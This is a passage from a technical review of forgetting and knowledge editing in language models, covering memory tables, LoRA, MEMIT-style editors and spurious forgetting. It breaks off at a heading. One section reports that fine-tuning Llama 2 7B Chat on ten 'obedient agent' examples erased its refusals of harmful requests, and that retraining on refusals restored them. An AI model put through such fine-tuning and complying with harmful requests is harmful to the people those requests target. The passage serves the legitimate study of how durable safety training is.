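| Where the updates go | Drift on learned inputs | Rise in error | Change in accuracy | Final accuracy |
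|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 39% | 0.31 | −7.3 points | 57% |
| Merged LoRA | 30% | 0.16 | −7.0 points | 69% |
| Shared LoRA | 38% | 0.30 | −11.7 points | 66% |

By this measure of error, the memory table lost as much on old tasks as shared LoRA, and nearly twice as much as merged LoRA. The table's accuracy fell less than shared LoRA's, but it had started lower. Just after learning Northern Sami, the model answered 13 of 64 test questions correctly with the table, compared with 31 or 32 with LoRA.

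Drift on general inputs therefore did not predict forgetting, but drift on learned inputs did. Across the 18 combinations of task and scheme, the rank correlation between drift on learned inputs and the rise in error was 0.85. Wu repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B, which has no memory table, by adding an empty one, and the correlation was 0.71. With the added table, drift on general inputs was only 5% on maths and 7% on code, yet the error on old tasks rose by 0.69, compared with 0.46 for merged LoRA and 0.89 for shared LoRA. The comparison is uneven because merged LoRA was trained on more examples per task than the other two methods.

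Wu also proves that the error on a task can rise by at most a fixed multiple of the drift on that task's own inputs. Like the bound for reworded prompts, this one doesn't take direction into account, so a large drift makes forgetting possible but not certain. The correlations suggest that large drifts usually do some harm, but the 18 points are not independent, since the same six tasks appear three times. Northern Sami and Navajo, the first two tasks, also had the most updates after them, which could raise both their drift and their error.

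Wu compared the margins of the original model with those of the final one, rather than measuring them after each update. On the seven tasks, the measurements therefore mix learning with forgetting, and the margins there mostly grew. The experiment supports the link between drift and forgetting, but it doesn't show learned answers losing their margins step by step, as they do in the example above.

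Unlike drift on learned inputs, the distance between the old and new tasks' hidden states can be measured before an update. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) tested whether this distance predicts forgetting in a model that handles both images and text. At each stage of a sequence of tasks, the paper measured how much the model's score changed on the old task furthest from the new one. Greater distance went with more forgetting, with a correlation of 0.78, but one pair of tasks accounts for much of that figure.

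### Why updates collide

Under the table scheme, a prompt's hidden state can change only if an update has rewritten a row that the prompt reads. General maths and code rarely use the rows for Navajo inflections, but old inflection tasks use many of the same rows as new ones. Each task shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier tasks, including the rows for the chat formatting that appears in every example. Wu presented the maths and coding problems without this formatting, so the results may understate how far general questions would drift in a chat.

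For LoRA, the collision depends on which inputs the new weights respond to. Any weight change $D$ can be split into separate directions, where direction $j$ has a strength $\sigma_j$ and responds to inputs along a vector $v_j$. If the rows of the matrix $K$ are the old inputs to a layer, the change in its outputs on them is

$$\lVert KD \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 \lVert K v_j \rVert^2.$$

An update harms older knowledge only if the old inputs lie at least partly along its directions, so even an update with few directions can do great harm, and one with many may do none. The shared adapter had to fit all seven tasks into 16 directions per weight matrix. Merged LoRA could use 16 new directions for each task, up to 112 in total, which gives it more room to avoid the old inputs. Wu considers this difference a structural reason for the gap between the two schemes, though training may not use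 the extra room well.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, look at a single training step. They estimate how a step on a new token $u$ changes the log-probability of an old answer $o$. Each token has a learning signal $g$, which is 1 minus the predicted probability for the correct token and minus the predicted probability for every other token. With a learning rate $\eta$, the estimate is

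$$\Delta \approx \eta\,(g_o \cdot g_u)(h_o \cdot h_u) + \text{the effect of changes in the earlier layers}.$$

The first term comes from training the output matrix, so it is absent from Wu's experiment, but it still shows how a conflict arises. For the old question, "Charles" has a probability of 0.88 and "Alfred" 0.12, so the signal is (0.12, −0.12). Suppose the correct answer to a new example is "Alfred", but the model again gives "Charles" a probability of 0.88. The new signal is (−0.88, 0.88), and the product of the two signals is −0.21. If the two hidden states are similar, the step lowers the probability of the old answer.

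If the model already gives "Alfred" 0.88 on the new prompt, the product is only −0.03. Ren and colleagues call forgetting from a few strong conflicts collision, and forgetting from many weak ones that add up erosion. Leaving out the new examples with the most extreme signals reduced collision, and giving new answers a separate response format reduced erosion. The second result fits Wu's finding that old and new tasks overlap in the rows for shared formatting.

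### Drift from one layer to the next

Write $E_\ell$ for the change in the hidden states that enter layer $\ell$. The change that leaves the layer is

$$E_{\ell+1} = S_\ell + P_\ell,$$

where $S_\ell$ comes from the layer's new weights and $P_\ell$ from its changed input. Applying this from the first layer to the last gives an upper limit on the drift at the output. Each layer's own contribution is multiplied by the most that each later layer can stretch a difference, and the results are added up. If 20 later layers can each stretch a difference by up to 10%, for example, a drift of length 1 can grow to at most 6.7.

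LoRA creates drift in every layer, while the memory table creates it only at the second layer and frozen weights carry it forward from there. On maths problems, the table's drift was zero at layer 1, 9% at layer 24 and 36% at layer 48. At the last layer, the feed-forward part turned a 22% change in its input into a 75% change in its output, although its weights had not changed. Later layers can also cancel drift. With shared LoRA, it rose from 13% at layer 1 to 139% at layer 36 and then fell to 100%.

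In a second experiment, *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) found an even larger difference between the inside of the model and its output. The model's original table was not edited, and all changes went into a separate, removable patch. A small network, trained in advance on ordinary text, determined what was written to the patch, so adding new material required no further training. The model received the same seven tasks in 35,000 writes, one per example.

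Between the end of each task and the end of the chain, drift on learned inputs averaged 18% at the output, compared with 39% for the trained table. At layer 9, however, it was above 180% for four of the six tasks. Measuring only the output would have missed these early changes, which later layers mostly absorbed.

Accuracy on old tasks fell by only 0.3 points, but this is weak evidence of retention because the model had hardly learned the tasks. Writing the examples reduced the number of correct answers across all seven tasks by 12, out of 448 questions. At the end the model answered 125 correctly, compared with 255 for the trained table.

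On general maths problems, the patch caused a drift of 188% at layer 2 and 42% at the output. Wu traced this to eight rows for a colon followed by a line break, a sequence that ended every maths prompt and appeared in every training example. Clearing those rows reduced the drift to 3% at layer 2 and 19% at the output, but it also removed nearly all of a small improvement in the model's predictions on maths. Shared rows like these may also explain why the trained table's drift on maths stopped growing after one task.

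### Drift from continued training

Drift can keep growing after a model has learned its new task. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language in which every symbol can be written in several equivalent ways. They then continued training on text that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, but their hidden states kept representing those forms as equivalent to the others until after far more training.

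The loss of the missing forms and the change in the hidden states depend differently on the learning rate. The training algorithm, Adam, moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whether the gradient is large or small. Over $t$ steps, a weight moves about $\eta t$ if the steps all go the same way, and about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their signs vary at random. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a change happen three times as fast if it has a consistent direction, and nine times as fast if it is accumulated noise. Across three learning rates, the loss of the missing forms followed the pattern for a consistent direction, and the change in the hidden states followed the pattern for accumulated noise.

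As a further check, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing against forms that were already unlikely. The hidden states changed on the same schedule as before, so continuing to suppress the missing forms didn't cause the change. A penalty for moving away from the original weights slowed or prevented the change.

If this applies to large models, the number of training steps matters as well as the number of tasks. Wu's chain has seven tasks of 125 steps each, or 875 in total, which may be too few to reveal slow drift. The evidence from realistic models is more limited. Luo and colleagues saw the same two stages in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, they saw the stages only in some cases.

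### Models that tolerate less change

The same change in the weights can damage one model more than another. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its initial training. The model improved throughout this training, but after fine-tuning on conversations, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token version was then about as good as one trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

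All these versions came from one training run, in which the learning rate also changed. To remove that complication, Springer and colleagues trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted web text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of initial training, as did the damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

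They explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the error by $\sigma^2$, but noise in the weights then disturbs that pattern. In a network with $d$ dimensions and noise of size $\gamma$, this adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the error. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the error by 4 and adds 1 back. Learning a pattern of strength 0.2 lowers it by 0.04 and adds 0.10, so the total error rises.

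These results qualify the idea that updates use up a fixed margin at a steady rate, because the damage from an update also depends on the model's earlier training. They don't show that each update makes the next one more harmful, since Springer and colleagues tested one round of fine-tuning at a time. The researchers also didn't find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then learns the new task less well.

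### Short chains and fixed wording

Wu concludes that developers should store a continually learning model's new knowledge only in its memory table, and merge changes into the ordinary weights only occasionally and after testing. Learning seven tasks changed 0.2% of the table's rows, and a developer who keeps a copy can restore them. But the recommendation depends on giving general abilities priority over newly learned ones, since merged LoRA learned the seven tasks better and lost less of them.

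The evidence comes from two models, one order of tasks and, for Qwen, a single training run. The schemes also differed in size. The LoRA adapters had about 80 million trainable numbers in use for any one token, while the table updates changed 8 to 24 million numbers per task. Seven tasks are also too few to show that the table's drift stays flat over hundreds of updates.

Wu asked all the questions about learned tasks in the format used for training. Drift on one wording doesn't determine drift on another, because the model starts from a different hidden state and reads different rows of the table when a question is reworded. With an early version of the patch method, a model with 0.6 billion parameters still answered all 16 questions about the first set of facts correctly after a second write. When Wu reworded the questions but kept the name of the person or thing they were about, it answered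 2 of 16 correctly, the same as with an empty memory.

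## The view that updated facts hold only near the wording they were taught in

Facts updated by knowledge editing can fail to appear when a question is reworded, as most did with Wu's early memory patch. On this view, an edit teaches the model a new response to one sentence, and the model gives that response only to inputs it represents similarly to that sentence.

### How an editor writes a fact

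MEMIT changes $W$, the last weight matrix in the feed-forward network, in several early layers. To replace a fact such as "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", it runs the beginning of the sentence through the model and records the key $k$, the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject, "Apple". With the weights fixed, it then searches for an output vector, the value $v$, that makes the model finish the sentence with the new answer. It then calculates a weight change that makes $W$ return approximately $v$ for the key $k$.

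Many weight changes would do this, and most would also damage unrelated facts. MEMIT picks one by least squares, balancing the error on the new facts against the change in the matrix's output for ordinary text. With the new keys as the columns of $K$ and the new values as the columns of $V$, the solution is

$$\Delta W = (V - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

The covariance term $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over many text samples, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia. It measures which directions are most common among ordinary keys, and the formula keeps the weight change small along them.

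For a single fact, let $r = v - Wk$ be the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The edit then changes the output for any input $x$ by

$$\Delta W x = r \cdot \frac{k^\top C^{-1} x}{1 + k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The change is always $r$ multiplied by the fraction. In an invented example, keys have two numbers, which are uncorrelated in ordinary text and have average squares of 4 and 0.04. If the edited key is (2, 0.2), the fraction is 0.67. A rewording that moves the key to (2, 0.4), a turn of less than 6 degrees, raises the fraction to 1. If the identity matrix replaces $C$, the fraction is 0.80 for the original key and 0.81 for the reworded one. The covariance term protects ordinary text by making the edit depend heavily on directions along which keys from ordinary text are usually small, so a small change along those directions has a large effect.

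### Tolerance radius and activation deviation

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, studied edits to several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. These facts share a key, and a matrix can return only one value for it, so a variant called MEMIT-Merge searches for a single value that produces all the new answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 99.2% of its edits succeeded when the prompt was the original sentence, but only 75.5% did when the prompt was an instruction to answer a question. The unedited model scored 26.0% on the instructions.

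In one case, the edits moved Nigeria's Imo State to the Welsh borough of Merthyr Tydfil, made Metz its capital, and set its coordinates to longitude 17 and latitude 48. When asked where Imo State is, the edited model named a region in Poland. The new coordinates are near Bratislava, a few hundred kilometres from that region, so the shared value may have mixed several edits together.

Two quantities describe the problem. The tolerance radius $R$ is the greatest length of random noise that one can add to the value while the model still reliably gives the new answer to the original prompt. Liu and colleagues lengthened the noise in small steps and required a probability of at least 0.9 for the answer. The activation deviation $D$ is the length of the change in the edit's output when a reworded prompt replaces the key $k$ with $\tilde k$:

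$$D = \lVert \Delta W(\tilde k - k) \rVert.$$

Their hypothesis is that an edit works for a new wording only if $D \le R$. The table gives averages over 200 samples.

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| $R$, one fact edited per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| $R$, several facts edited together | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| $D$, with the covariance term | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| $D$, with the identity matrix instead | 17.4 | 2.2 |

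They explain the fall in $R$ by the gradients, the directions in which the search would move the value for each fact. They argue that only a small region can suit several facts at once because these gradients are nearly perpendicular. But perpendicular gradients don't conflict as opposite ones would, since a small step that helps one fact leaves the others unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the search takes 35 steps and penalises long vectors, so several facts have to share the steps and vector length that a single fact would have to itself.

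The wide range of wordings over which a single edit holds may also be a fault. Zhang, Ye and colleagues, in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, found that edited models assign disproportionately high probability to the new answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that this overfitting explains why earlier work on isolated edits missed the problem with instructions. A model that tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up will also produce it when the question is reworded.

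They attribute the size of $D$ to the covariance term. Rewording barely changed the key's direction (the cosine between old and new keys was 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen), so the matrix must have magnified the difference, as in the example with two numbers. Their derivation doesn't establish this, because it assumes that $K^\top C^{-1}(\tilde k - k)$ is close to zero, and by the formula for $\Delta W$ the deviation would then be close to zero too. The measurements are better evidence, since replacing $C$ reduced $D$ by a third in Qwen, though only by about 15% in Llama.

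### Whether the radius decides the answer

Liu and colleagues call the failure "deterministic", meaning that it follows from $D$ exceeding $R$, but their evidence is much weaker than this claim. With MEMIT-Merge, the average $D$ exceeds the average $R$ in both models, yet both still succeeded on about 75% of the instructions. The hypothesis is about individual edits, so testing it requires checking whether the edits that fail are the ones whose $D$ exceeds their $R$, which two averages can't show.

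$R$ and $D$ also differ in direction, since $R$ comes from noise in random directions and $D$ from a shift in one particular direction. The vectors in Qwen2.5 7B have 3,584 numbers, so random noise of length 23.3 typically moves the value only about 0.4 (23.3 divided by the square root of 3,584) along any given direction. Direction matters here as it does for displacement, so a rewording could change the answer when $D$ is far smaller than $R$, or leave it unchanged when $D$ is much larger. $R$ is measured on the original sentence, but later layers also process the new words of the question, which could change the answer even if $D$ were zero.

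The repair, RoSE, targets both quantities. It replaces the covariance term with the identity matrix and averages the gradient over eight wordings of each fact while searching for the value. Success on the instructions rose from 75.5% to 86.7% in Qwen and from 75.1% to 87.3% in Llama. Either change alone gave lower scores than the full repair but still beat MEMIT-Merge. In Llama, the identity matrix alone leaves $D$ at 2.2, above the old radius of 1.7, so meeting the condition also requires a better value.

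Dropping the covariance term could have damaged unrelated facts, but success on those facts barely changed (63.8% before, 63.3% after, in Qwen). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the keys of different subjects being almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.04. Closely related subjects are an exception. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a cosine of about 0.5, and after the model was edited to output that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it gave the same answer for the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps the covariance term. These tests used small batches, though, and small overlaps between keys could add up over thousands of edits.

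RoSE is also less reliable when edits are made one after another. In Llama, its overall score, an average of success on the edits, on paraphrases and on unrelated facts, was 67.3% after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40. In Qwen, it still led the other methods after 40 edits, with 64.9%. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in Llama to accumulated shifts that exceed the tolerance radius, but other kinds of interference could also explain a falling score. RoSE did only modestly on a harder test of 893 questions about people in seven long conversations, with word-overlap scores of 21.9% in Qwen and 24.5% in Llama, compared with 11.3% and 9.4% for the unedited models.

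### Facts that depend on the text before them

Fine-tuning on ordinary text can also tie a fact to the text around it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on passages that each contained several facts, then asked about the facts one by one. The models recalled facts from the start of a passage best. For facts near the end, scores fell by up to 56.0% on a measure of word overlap and 38.3% on a measure of similarity in meaning.

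Zhou and colleagues call the cause context reliance. The model may learn "Messi won the 2022 World Cup" as the continuation of a passage that starts with Messi's birth date. Someone who asks what Messi won in 2022 doesn't supply that passage. When they put the preceding text back, making sure it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost fully recovered for facts that came late in a passage. Part of the recovery may have happened because any relevant text would help, even with a model that had never trained on the passage.

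A theorem shows how a single training step can make an updated fact depend on its context. It assumes a simplified model that attends almost entirely to one relevant word and one context word. In an invented example, the relevant word has the vector (1, 0), the context word has (0, 1), and the model averages them to (0.5, 0.5). An old, wrong answer has the output vector (2, 0), so it scores 1. Training on the new answer adds a multiple of the average to its output vector, giving, say, (1.5, 1.5), which scores 1.5 and wins. Without the context word, the input is (1, 0), so the new answer still scores 1.5 but the old one scores 2 and wins. The training step was large enough to beat the old answer only when the context word lowered the old answer's score.

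Two simple remedies failed. Training on separate sentences helped late facts slightly but hurt early ones, probably because words such as "he" no longer had anyone to refer to. Training on paraphrases of the whole passage lowered recall at every position. Another method, COIN, trains the model to make similar predictions from the full text and from only the last few tokens. With COIN, word overlap declined by 22.9% from early to late facts, instead of 41.8%.

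Zhou and colleagues also tested two editors designed for long texts, UnKE and AnyEdit, which attach a passage to a specially written query. Earlier work showed that a model edited with AnyEdit can reproduce the passage when given that query. On questions about the individual facts, models edited with either method scored almost the same as the unedited model.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has edited it. One experiment on Llama 3 8B compared how many of 50 edited facts and 100 previously known facts the model kept after training on general instructions. With ROME, it kept 37% of the edited facts and 82% of the old ones. When the edits were made by direct fine-tuning, it kept 63% and 83%. With MALMEN, which trains a second network to produce the edits, it kept about 82% of both, but the editing alone had already made the model lose about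 a fifth of its old facts.

Edited facts fared worse even though they began with larger margins. Their answers had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the old facts. Later training must therefore have lowered the margins of the edited answers much more, so checking margins just after an edit can't show how long it will last. In one case, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the model gave Apple a probability of 99%. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, the most likely answer was Intel, not the original Microsoft.

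A plausible reason is that an edit changes a few layers using one sentence, whereas the model learned its older facts from many wordings and probably stores them across many layers. Consistent with this, adding paraphrases when making the edit improved retention. Freezing the layers that held the edit also helped, but made the new task harder to learn.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, made a broader comparison of 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows the success rate for 1,000 edits on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, before and after training on common-sense questions unrelated to the edits.

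| Editor and model | After editing | Then LoRA | Then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51% | 47% | 10% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93% | 50% | 24% |

Edits usually decayed after fine-tuning, but how much depended heavily on the model. With MEMIT on GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning even raised the success rate by 3.4 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some edits in a large batch block others, and that fine-tuning can undo this. After an edit meant to make English the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, one model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Training on question answering may also have simply taught the model to give the right kind of answer, in this case a language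 rather than a country.

They also counted how many successful edits later failed. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J followed by LoRA, 25% of the successful edits later failed, while the success rate fell by 40 points. The success rate can't fall by more points than the percentage of edits that fail, so the two figures must use different criteria for success, which makes the counts on ZsRE hard to interpret.

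AlphaEdit was more fragile than MEMIT in most of these comparisons. It writes its changes along directions that ordinary text hardly uses, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite those directions because errors there don't affect the training score. That is doubtful, because training mostly changes a matrix along the directions of its inputs, which rarely include these. Another possible explanation is Wu's objection that continued training changes the keys, so the edited subject's new key may no longer match the edit.

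Fine-tuning shifted the hidden states much further than editing did, and in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's shift. A perpendicular shift moves the state somewhere new instead of reversing the edit, which fits the appearance of answers that match neither the original fact nor the edit, such as Intel. In another example, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's city from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model's answer was London.

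One result from Cheng and colleagues seems to contradict the benefit of freezing edited layers. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact, a set of invented facts, they report a success rate of 91% when they fine-tuned every layer, 58% when they tuned only the edited layers and 60% when they tuned only the others. But their main results for the same model, editor and dataset give 52% and 57% after fine-tuning all layers with LoRA and its variant DoRA. The 91% matches their figure for GPT2-XL to two decimal places. If the comparison mixed up the two models, tuning some layers erased about as many edits as tuning all of them. Either way, freezing the edited layers didn't preserve the edits, presumably because the layers around them still changed.

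### Thousands of edits in a row

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits one at a time in each of four models. When each edit was made without accounting for the earlier ones, the models typically broke down after a few hundred and lost both the edited facts and general language ability. The standard update protects the keys of ordinary text but not those of previous edits. Adding the previous keys to the protected set kept the models usable for thousands of edits. Making all 10,000 edits in one batch worked even better, but developers don't receive all their corrections at once.

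They closed this gap with an update that gives the same weights as the batch solution after every edit. It computes the target value $v$ with the original model, then writes only the difference between that target and what the current weights return:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + (v - W_t k)\,k^\top A^{-1}.$$

Here $A$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys of ordinary text and all edits so far, including the new one. Each edit can reuse what earlier edits contributed, so the weights don't accumulate unnecessary changes.

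The team also derived limits on how large the weights can become. If updates ignore earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits, because each one can add the same amount. If updates protect earlier keys, $A$ keeps growing, and the largest possible change at edit $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Over 10,000 edits, the $1/t$ terms add up to only about 10. For the batch-equivalent update, the limit doesn't grow at all. But these limits assume that keys and target changes stay below a fixed size, and that assumption fails once a model starts to break down. In one version of MEMIT that protected earlier keys, the weights grew suddenly at around 6,000 edits, and accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply at the same time.

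The table shows how Qwen3-8B did with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT.

| Benchmark and number of edits | Original prompt | Paraphrased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% |
| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8% | 89.1% |
| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% |

General knowledge held up, with MMLU accuracy at 72.5% after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 70.5% after 10,000. But even after 1,000 edits, nearly half of the new answers failed when the prompt was paraphrased. The gap between original and paraphrased prompts did not widen with further edits, going from 44 points to 42. Stable weights therefore kept the edits working about as well as they had at the start, but did not make them work for more wordings.

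Methods that apply many edits per step can remain stable for even longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines editors that rescale each edit's gradient using the average and spread of all the gradients so far. Two of these editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, remained stable over 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in 200 steps. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed. The editors did better on the second half of the sequence after completing the first half than when they started in the middle, so early edits helped later ones.

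Ma and colleagues explain this as a matter of sample size. Early on, one batch can change the running average a lot, because a batch of 100 edits is half of all the data in the second step but only 0.5% in the last. Better estimates keep the weight changes small and nearly perpendicular to one another, so they interfere less. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts less over time, and their running estimates did settle in this way. This is evidence against the idea that every update makes a model harder to update, though it concerns how well new edits take hold, not how long the earliest ones last.

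### Teaching a fact in several wordings

Averaging gradients over several wordings helped RoSE, and paraphrases helped edits survive fine-tuning, but paraphrases made results worse in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. This may be because they paraphrased whole passages, so the same information probably still came before each fact. RoSE varies the prompt for a single fact, so the model is trained to give that answer to several different prompts.

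*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models with a memory table, such as the one Wu trained. When a prompt ends in "the employer of Alex", the model may look up the row for "of Alex", while in "Where does Alex work?" it looks up the row for "does Alex" when it reaches the name. An edit that changes only the first row does not change the model's answer to the question.

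EngramEdit therefore has the model write several versions of the request and searches for one shift, $\delta$, that makes the new answer likely on average across all of them. It then spreads this shift over the rows that the versions read. Let $A$ be a table of ones and zeros recording which version reads which row, and $B$ the list of wanted shifts, one per version. The row changes $U$ minimise

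$$\lVert AU - B \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $u_j$ is the change to row $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for rows that belong to short or common phrases, because many unrelated prompts read those too. If several versions share a row, the solution makes one compromise change to it instead of letting each version overwrite the last.

On CounterFact, EngramEdit succeeded on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of paraphrases it had not seen, while the best rival method reached 67.1% on the paraphrases. On ZsRE, EngramEdit scored 93.7% on paraphrases and the best rival scored 79.0%. Fine-tuning only the table entries for the subject succeeded on 99.0% of the original CounterFact prompts but only 59.1% of the paraphrases, so storing a fact in the table was not enough to make the edit hold across paraphrases. EngramEdit also left unrelated facts mostly intact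 on CounterFact, scoring 85.2% on them compared with 86.8% before editing. Cai and colleagues report that unrelated knowledge and general abilities changed little as edits accumulated.

The generated versions reword the text around the subject's name but are unlikely to misspell the name. A typo there would usually split the name into different tokens, so the model would use rows that none of the versions had changed. A model that recalls an edited fact across paraphrases may therefore still fail to recall it when the name is misspelled.

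## The view that updates hide facts and do not erase them

A model can produce an edited fact under one wording of a prompt but not another, and the same can happen with older knowledge after an update. On this view, much of what researchers measure as forgetting is lost access, meaning that the fact survives in the weights but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. If so, a different prompt, some retraining or a small correction to the weights can bring the knowledge back.

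### Abilities that came back

In 2024 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that a different prompt can restore abilities a model seems to have lost in fine-tuning. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) summarises their explanation that fine-tuning makes a model more likely to treat any prompt as one of the tasks it has just trained on, and that prompts unlike the new training data avoid this. For example, a model fine-tuned to summarise might summarise a paragraph when a user asks for a translation, but translate it correctly when the user phrases the request in a way that never appeared in the new data. In 2025 Huashan Sun and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks by adding part of a worked solution, or even a meaningless suffix, to the prompt.

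Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used retraining instead of new prompts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They treat performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and task alignment, which is the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. When a model loses only task alignment, they call it spurious forgetting.

The first test used Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard safety test. Fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient agent lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. The original model then wrote refusals to ten harmful requests, and fine-tuning the damaged model on those refusals raised its score to about 99%. Much of the original safety training had probably survived, since ten examples could hardly replace it. But ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse everything,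 and a test made up only of harmful requests wouldn't reveal that.

Their second test, on facts, avoids this problem. They trained a model on text about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts had survived, they retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A model can't learn one person's birthday from another's, so correct answers on the second half had to come from the earlier training. Accuracy on that half was nearly 100% when they retrained after the first 150 steps, and 96% at the end of the stage.

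The facts had therefore survived, but restoring access to them took about 300,000 of the old questions, half of the total at six per person. Preventing the loss was also difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question training, which suggests that those steps undid that training. Freezing the seven lowest layers and stopping early raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without any old data. Keeping 20% of the old data in the training mix raised it to 77%.

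### A collapse that partly reverses itself

Palit and colleagues looked for the internal change that hides a model's old facts. They trained a small Transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people each. For every attribute, such as hometown or employer, they split the possible answers into two halves and drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

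Recall of group A's facts fell to 12% within about 50 steps. It partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, then declined slowly. In a second model, with feed-forward layers as well as attention, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without the sharp early drop.

At the lowest point in the first model, the correct answer still ranked above every other answer in its own half for 86% of group A's facts. The model could still distinguish one person's hometown from another's, but answers from the other half now scored higher.

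Palit and colleagues explain this with a two-layer model that stores each fact as a key and an answer. The key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is a part that all keys share, $e_i$ is a part specific to that fact, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much they share. In "The hometown of [name] is", the sentence pattern supplies the shared part and the name supplies the specific part. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state.

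Training on a new fact also moves the hidden states of old facts, in proportion to the overlap between the keys. For an old fact $a$ and $n$ new facts $b$,

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b,$$

where $\delta_b$ is the direction in which moving fact $b$'s hidden state would increase its error fastest. In a space with many dimensions, the specific parts of two keys are nearly perpendicular, so every overlap is close to $\alpha$. With $\bar\delta$ for the average of the $\delta_b$, this leaves

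$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the old fact $a$, so all the old hidden states drift in the same direction at the same speed. Palit and colleagues call this drift the common shift.

The shift is large only if the errors on the new facts push the model in the same direction. At first the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the possible answers, but all the correct answers lie in one half, so every error pushes towards that half. The correct answer within that half varies from person to person, so the pushes towards particular answers mostly cancel.

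A common shift adds the same amount to a given token's logit for every old question, if one ignores normalisation. Suppose "Boston" leads every other city in its own half by 3 and the best city in the other half by 2. Adding 5 to every city in the other half puts one of them 3 ahead of "Boston". "Boston" still leads its own half by 3, and subtracting 5 from the cities in the other half would restore the answer to this and every other hometown question that failed in this way.

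### Why training pulls the shift back

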